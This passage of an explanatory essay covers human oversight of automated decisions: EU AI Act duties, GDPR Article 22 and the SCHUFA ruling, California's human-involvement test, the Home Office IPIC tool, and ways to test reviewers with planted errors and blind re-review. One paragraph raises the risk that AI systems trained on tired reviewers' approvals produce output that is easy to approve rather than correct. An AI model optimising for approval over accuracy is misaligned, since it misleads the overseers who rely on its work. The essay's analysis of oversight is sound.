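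The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026 until an amendment in July 2026 postponed it.

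Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but doubt the requirement will achieve much. The duty falls on the provider, which can put a warning in the manual or on the screen. But the deployer controls workload, training and how supervisors treat staff, all of which affect the bias.

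Providers may decide that a warning is enough, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it shouldn't be, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Evidence from Akter and colleagues supports this argument. When they warned analysts about anchoring, the analysts agreed with the model's labels almost as often as without the warning.

The clause will also be hard to enforce. One bad decision can't show that a reviewer has automation bias, and a court may not know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier expect cases to depend on experts who examine the working conditions and records such as time stamps. An expert could use records like Consult's, which show how long reviewers spent on each answer, although a short time may be enough for a one-line answer.

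Article 26 has the most useful provision for a fault in the scheme. Deployers must monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. That could cover a boundary that came from a quota, like the one in Poland. But someone has to discover the fault first, and neither article specifies whether overseers must see many cases together or only one at a time.

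### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Where an exception applies, the person can generally still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

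In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited how far an organisation can avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score and outlined its method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It argued that lenders made the decisions.

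The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency wouldn't have to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

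The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it doesn't settle what happens when the same agency calculates a score and reviews it. The court also set no numerical threshold for "strongly". One obvious measure is how often a lender's decisions agree with the score, but staff who read every file carefully might reach the same conclusions without it. Withholding the score in some cases at random, as the Wisconsin trial did, would give better evidence of its influence.

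The judgment comes closer to covering the scheme than Article 14 does. It describes scoring as placing a person in a group with comparable characteristics and predicting that the person will behave like the others. Any national law that authorises such decisions must require appropriate statistical procedures, measures to keep the risk of errors low, and protection against discrimination. These duties fall on the company. The person's right to human intervention covers only their own case, and the employee who reconsiders it may know no more about the groups than that person does.

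### California's test of human involvement

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. *FSOR Appendix B*, from the state's privacy agency (CPPA), explains that the requirements apply when a business uses the technology for a significant decision. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, according to Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations*.

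The regulations, quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), count a review as human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. If a reviewer meets all three conditions, the tool falls outside these rules, as the National Law Review explains. Businesses therefore have a strong incentive to say that their reviewers qualify.

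An earlier version, CPPA's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024), also covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a person's decision, which is close to the European court's test. Under the final wording, a lender whose staff analyse each file can fall outside the rules even if they nearly always follow the score.

| | What the law requires for a single case | Closest duty concerning the scheme |
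|---|---|---|
| **AI Act** | An overseer can interpret the output and override it | The deployer monitors the system and suspends it if it creates a serious enough risk |
| **GDPR** | A person can usually ask for human intervention and contest the decision | The company uses appropriate statistical procedures and guards against errors and discrimination |
| **California's test** | The reviewer analyses the output and other information, and can change the decision | None |

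California's second condition is the most demanding because it requires the reviewer to do something, not just be able to do it. But a reviewer could meet all three conditions on every water complaint and still never learn that the scheme had no group for water quality.

### Does requiring oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. People are mostly unable to provide that oversight, he says, but the rules still make a flawed tool look legitimate. An agency can then adopt the tool, present the official who approves each result as the safeguard, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

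The Polish profiling case fits this argument well, because clerks approved nearly every profile but couldn't see that the boundaries came from a quota. Allegheny County's hotline staff are evidence against the first premise as a general rule, because they compensated for many scores that were too low. But they seem not to have noticed the computer fault that caused those scores, so Green's worry that oversight leaves the tool unrepaired applies even where reviewers do well.

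Green would require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval before adopting it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. An experiment is needed to find out whether reviewers press an override button in the right cases, because a checklist can only confirm that the button is there.

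A test before launch may also miss problems that develop later. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that people who had come to rely on an AI system's direct answers were less able to notice its later errors, even obvious ones. Spatola wants agencies to repeat such tests after staff have used a system for some time, and warns that review can otherwise become "procedural theater".

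The other reply is to redesign the reviewer's job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers should treat the needs of human overseers as seriously as the AI's capabilities. Their many proposals include mandatory breaks, rotation between tasks and pay that doesn't depend on output. Most of these come from research on other kinds of automation, so an organisation that adopts them still has to test whether its own reviewers improve. If the reviewers don't improve, the organisation should not, in Green's view, rely on them to make the tool acceptable.

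### The Home Office's IPIC tool

Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what officials should do next with a migrant's case. The Home Office told the ICO, the British data protection regulator, that the tool applies "business rules", which include or exclude records that meet certain conditions. It said this saves staff from searching for the next case to consider.

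The campaign group Privacy International spent a year obtaining documents about IPIC through freedom of information requests. The training materials mention recommendations on deportations, bail conditions and applications from EU citizens to stay in the country. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and they have less time to change an accepted recommendation than a rejected one.

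In August 2025 the group filed a 94-page complaint, reported by Computer Weekly, arguing that such "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The documents support the claim about the design, but they don't show how many recommendations officials accept or how many they would reject if rejecting took no extra work. A similar requirement made people reject fewer figures in Beck and colleagues' experiment, so the design probably has some effect at the Home Office, but the size of that effect is unknown.

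If the Home Office dropped the requirement, developers would lose the reasons for rejections, which can help them find out what a rule gets wrong. It could instead ask for a reason in both cases, so that rejecting a recommendation would no longer take more work than accepting it. For example, officials could record the most important fact in the file before the accept and reject buttons appear. This would take time on every case, and officials might start entering the same phrase each time, so it would need testing too.

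### Time, evidence and authority

Equal effort won't help reviewers who have no time to read. Someone who needs six minutes per file can read 70 in a seven-hour day. If the target is 140, the reviewer has to skip half the files or spend half the time needed on each, and training won't change that. An organisation can check its target before launch by timing people who do the task without the model.

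Reviewers also need evidence that doesn't come from the model, as the hotline staff in Allegheny County had. A screen with only the model's inputs would have shown them the same wrong zeros that the model used.

Formal authority to override is not enough if reviewers take a risk by using it. Polish clerks had that authority but feared trouble with their supervisors if they used it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and making sure reviewers don't benefit personally when an output is approved. A manager can also judge each override by what the reviewer knew at the time, so that following the model is not always the safer choice for the reviewer.

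### From repeated overrides to a better scheme

An override corrects a single case. Overrides can lead to a change in the scheme only if someone counts them by group and has the power to redraw the groups.

Suppose the water company's reviewers change 5% of labels overall but 15 of the 100 under one heading. If that heading were no different from the others, chance would produce 15 or more changes less than once in 1,000 months. The company should find out whether the definition is vague, the model is bad at applying it, or the reviewers have misunderstood it. Three changes among 20 complaints is also 15%, but chance would produce at least that many about once in 13 months. For small groups, the company has to combine several months of results before it can learn much.

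Frequent overrides can also indicate a badly placed cut-off, as they may have in Wisconsin. A court that only records each override individually will keep producing recommendations that its judge rejects.

Counting overrides would not have exposed the missing group for water quality, because reviewers had no reason to change any of those labels. To find it, the company would need a separate button meaning "this label is right, but the headings miss something important", with space for a note. Consult's "None of the above" is not a substitute, because it is for answers that fit no theme. If reviewers used the new button for just one in five of the sixty brown-water complaints, the company would have 12 notes about discoloured water from different headings. Someone who read the notes together could add a heading for it.

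If an outside provider controls the headings, the deployer needs a contract that obliges the provider to respond. The AI Act's duty to inform the provider applies only to high-risk systems.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can test its reviewers by mixing cases with known answers into their ordinary work. It starts with outputs that at least two people have independently confirmed as correct. It gives some of these a plausible wrong label and leaves the rest unchanged. After the reviewer decides, it restores the correct label before anyone acts on the case.

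The share of planted errors that the reviewer accepts estimates undercorrection. Estimating overcorrection requires the untouched cases too, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend scoring both, and point out that planted errors only measure how well reviewers detect the kinds of error that someone planted. A company worried about rule-breaking labels should therefore plant some of those as well as obvious misplacements.

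The number of test cases matters a lot. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals, which show how far the true rate could plausibly be from the result.

| Test cases | Result | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| **25 planted errors** | 15 caught (60%) | 41% to 77% |
| **100 planted errors** | 60 caught (60%) | 50% to 69% |
| **400 planted errors** | 240 caught (60%) | 55% to 65% |
| **100 correct outputs** | 4 changed (4%) | 2% to 10% |
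| **400 correct outputs** | 16 changed (4%) | 2.5% to 6.4% |

A test with 100 planted errors and 400 correct outputs is a reasonable start, but it may not show whether the review is worth having. Suppose a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs and the reviewer's true catch rate is 60%, or 30 errors. If the reviewer also changes 2.5% of the 950 correct outputs, that adds about 24 errors, and the review leaves six fewer than before. If the reviewer changes 6.4%, that adds about 61 errors and leaves 31 more than before. The company would need about 1,600 correct outputs in the test to halve the range between those two rates.

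Gan and Gan give similar advice for d′, which measures how well a reviewer tells wrong outputs from correct ones. If reviewers catch half the wrong outputs and reject 5% of the correct ones, a test with 100 wrong and 100 correct outputs estimates d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. Raising the number of correct outputs to 400 reduces the standard error to 0.16. When reviewers rarely reject correct outputs, most of the uncertainty comes from the correct outputs, so adding more of those helps most.

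Planted errors also change the task. If a reviewer sees 1,000 outputs a month and 20 are naturally wrong, planting 20 more doubles the error rate to 4%. If this makes reviewers more alert, the test will overstate how well they do without planted errors. At 20 planted errors a month, one reviewer would need five months to see 100. Ten reviewers could together see 100 in two weeks, but the result would describe the group and not any one person.

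Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure instead of the job. The table shows that two reviewers who catch 12 and 18 of 25 planted errors may be equally good, which is another reason not to rank individuals this way.

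### Having someone decide again, blind

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, so an organisation also needs to check ordinary decisions. In a *blind re-review*, a second person decides a random sample of finished cases without seeing the model's output or the first reviewer's decision. This can expose errors that the first reviewer accepted because the model had suggested them.

Suppose the company re-reviews 300 finished complaints and 15 of the original decisions were wrong. That would put the error rate after review at 5%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 8%. But the second reader makes mistakes too. If they get one complaint in ten wrong, they will disagree with about 28 of the 285 correct decisions and most of the 15 wrong ones. About two thirds of the disagreements will then be the second reader's mistakes, and a company that counted every disagreement as an error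 in the original decision would put the error rate at about 14%.

A third person should therefore settle the disagreements, without knowing who made which decision. That person would have about 42 complaints to reread, which is manageable. The method still misses any case that both readers got wrong. It also does not test the headings themselves, unless the company asks the second reader to suggest better ones.

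The organisation should draw the sample from both accepted and rejected outputs. Managers naturally look at rejections first, because someone may complain about those decisions. If they check only rejections, they will find needless changes but never the errors that reviewers missed, and reviewers will soon learn that accepting is safer.

### Reviewers who get out of practice

A reviewer who passes these tests in the first year may fail them in the fifth. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. Likewise, a reviewer who only approves labels gets little practice at working them out from scratch.

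Tired reviewers could also make the model worse, because developers often train AI systems on people's approvals. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may produce systems whose output is easy to approve rather than right. They present this as a risk, not as a measured effect.

The most direct evidence on lost skill comes from medicine. Gan and Gan describe a study at several centres of how often doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the centres introduced AI assistance. The study was observational, so a change in patients or in effort could explain some of the fall. In simulator tests, pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires.

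Gan and Gan also use a mathematical model to show why a sensible organisation might let skills decline. In the model, staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. As the checker improves, a given amount of human skill prevents fewer errors, so the organisation gains less by paying for staff to practise.

| Simulated share of errors caught | While the checker works | When it first fails |
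|---|---|---|
| **Less informative checker** | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| **More informative checker** | 99.3% | 21.5% |

These figures depend on Gan and Gan's assumptions, but they do show that good results with the model running are weak evidence of what people could do without it. An organisation that plans to fall back on its reviewers therefore has to test them with the model switched off.

Retraining after a failure may come too late. Suppose skill falls by 10% a month without practice, and new training takes four months to have any effect. Reviewers would have to start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times the required level to remain good enough through the fourth month.

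Some industries already require practice. A licensed operator of an American nuclear reactor must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, and one who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check automated work, with the amount of practice based on how well they do in unaided tests.

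People who review groupings can practise and help test the model at the same time. If the water company's staff spent a day each quarter sorting fresh complaints without the model, their labels could also serve as the independent sample for testing it. They could spend the first hour writing their own headings, before seeing the company's five. Reviewers who only confirm labels never practise writing headings, which is the part of the work most likely to produce one for brown water.
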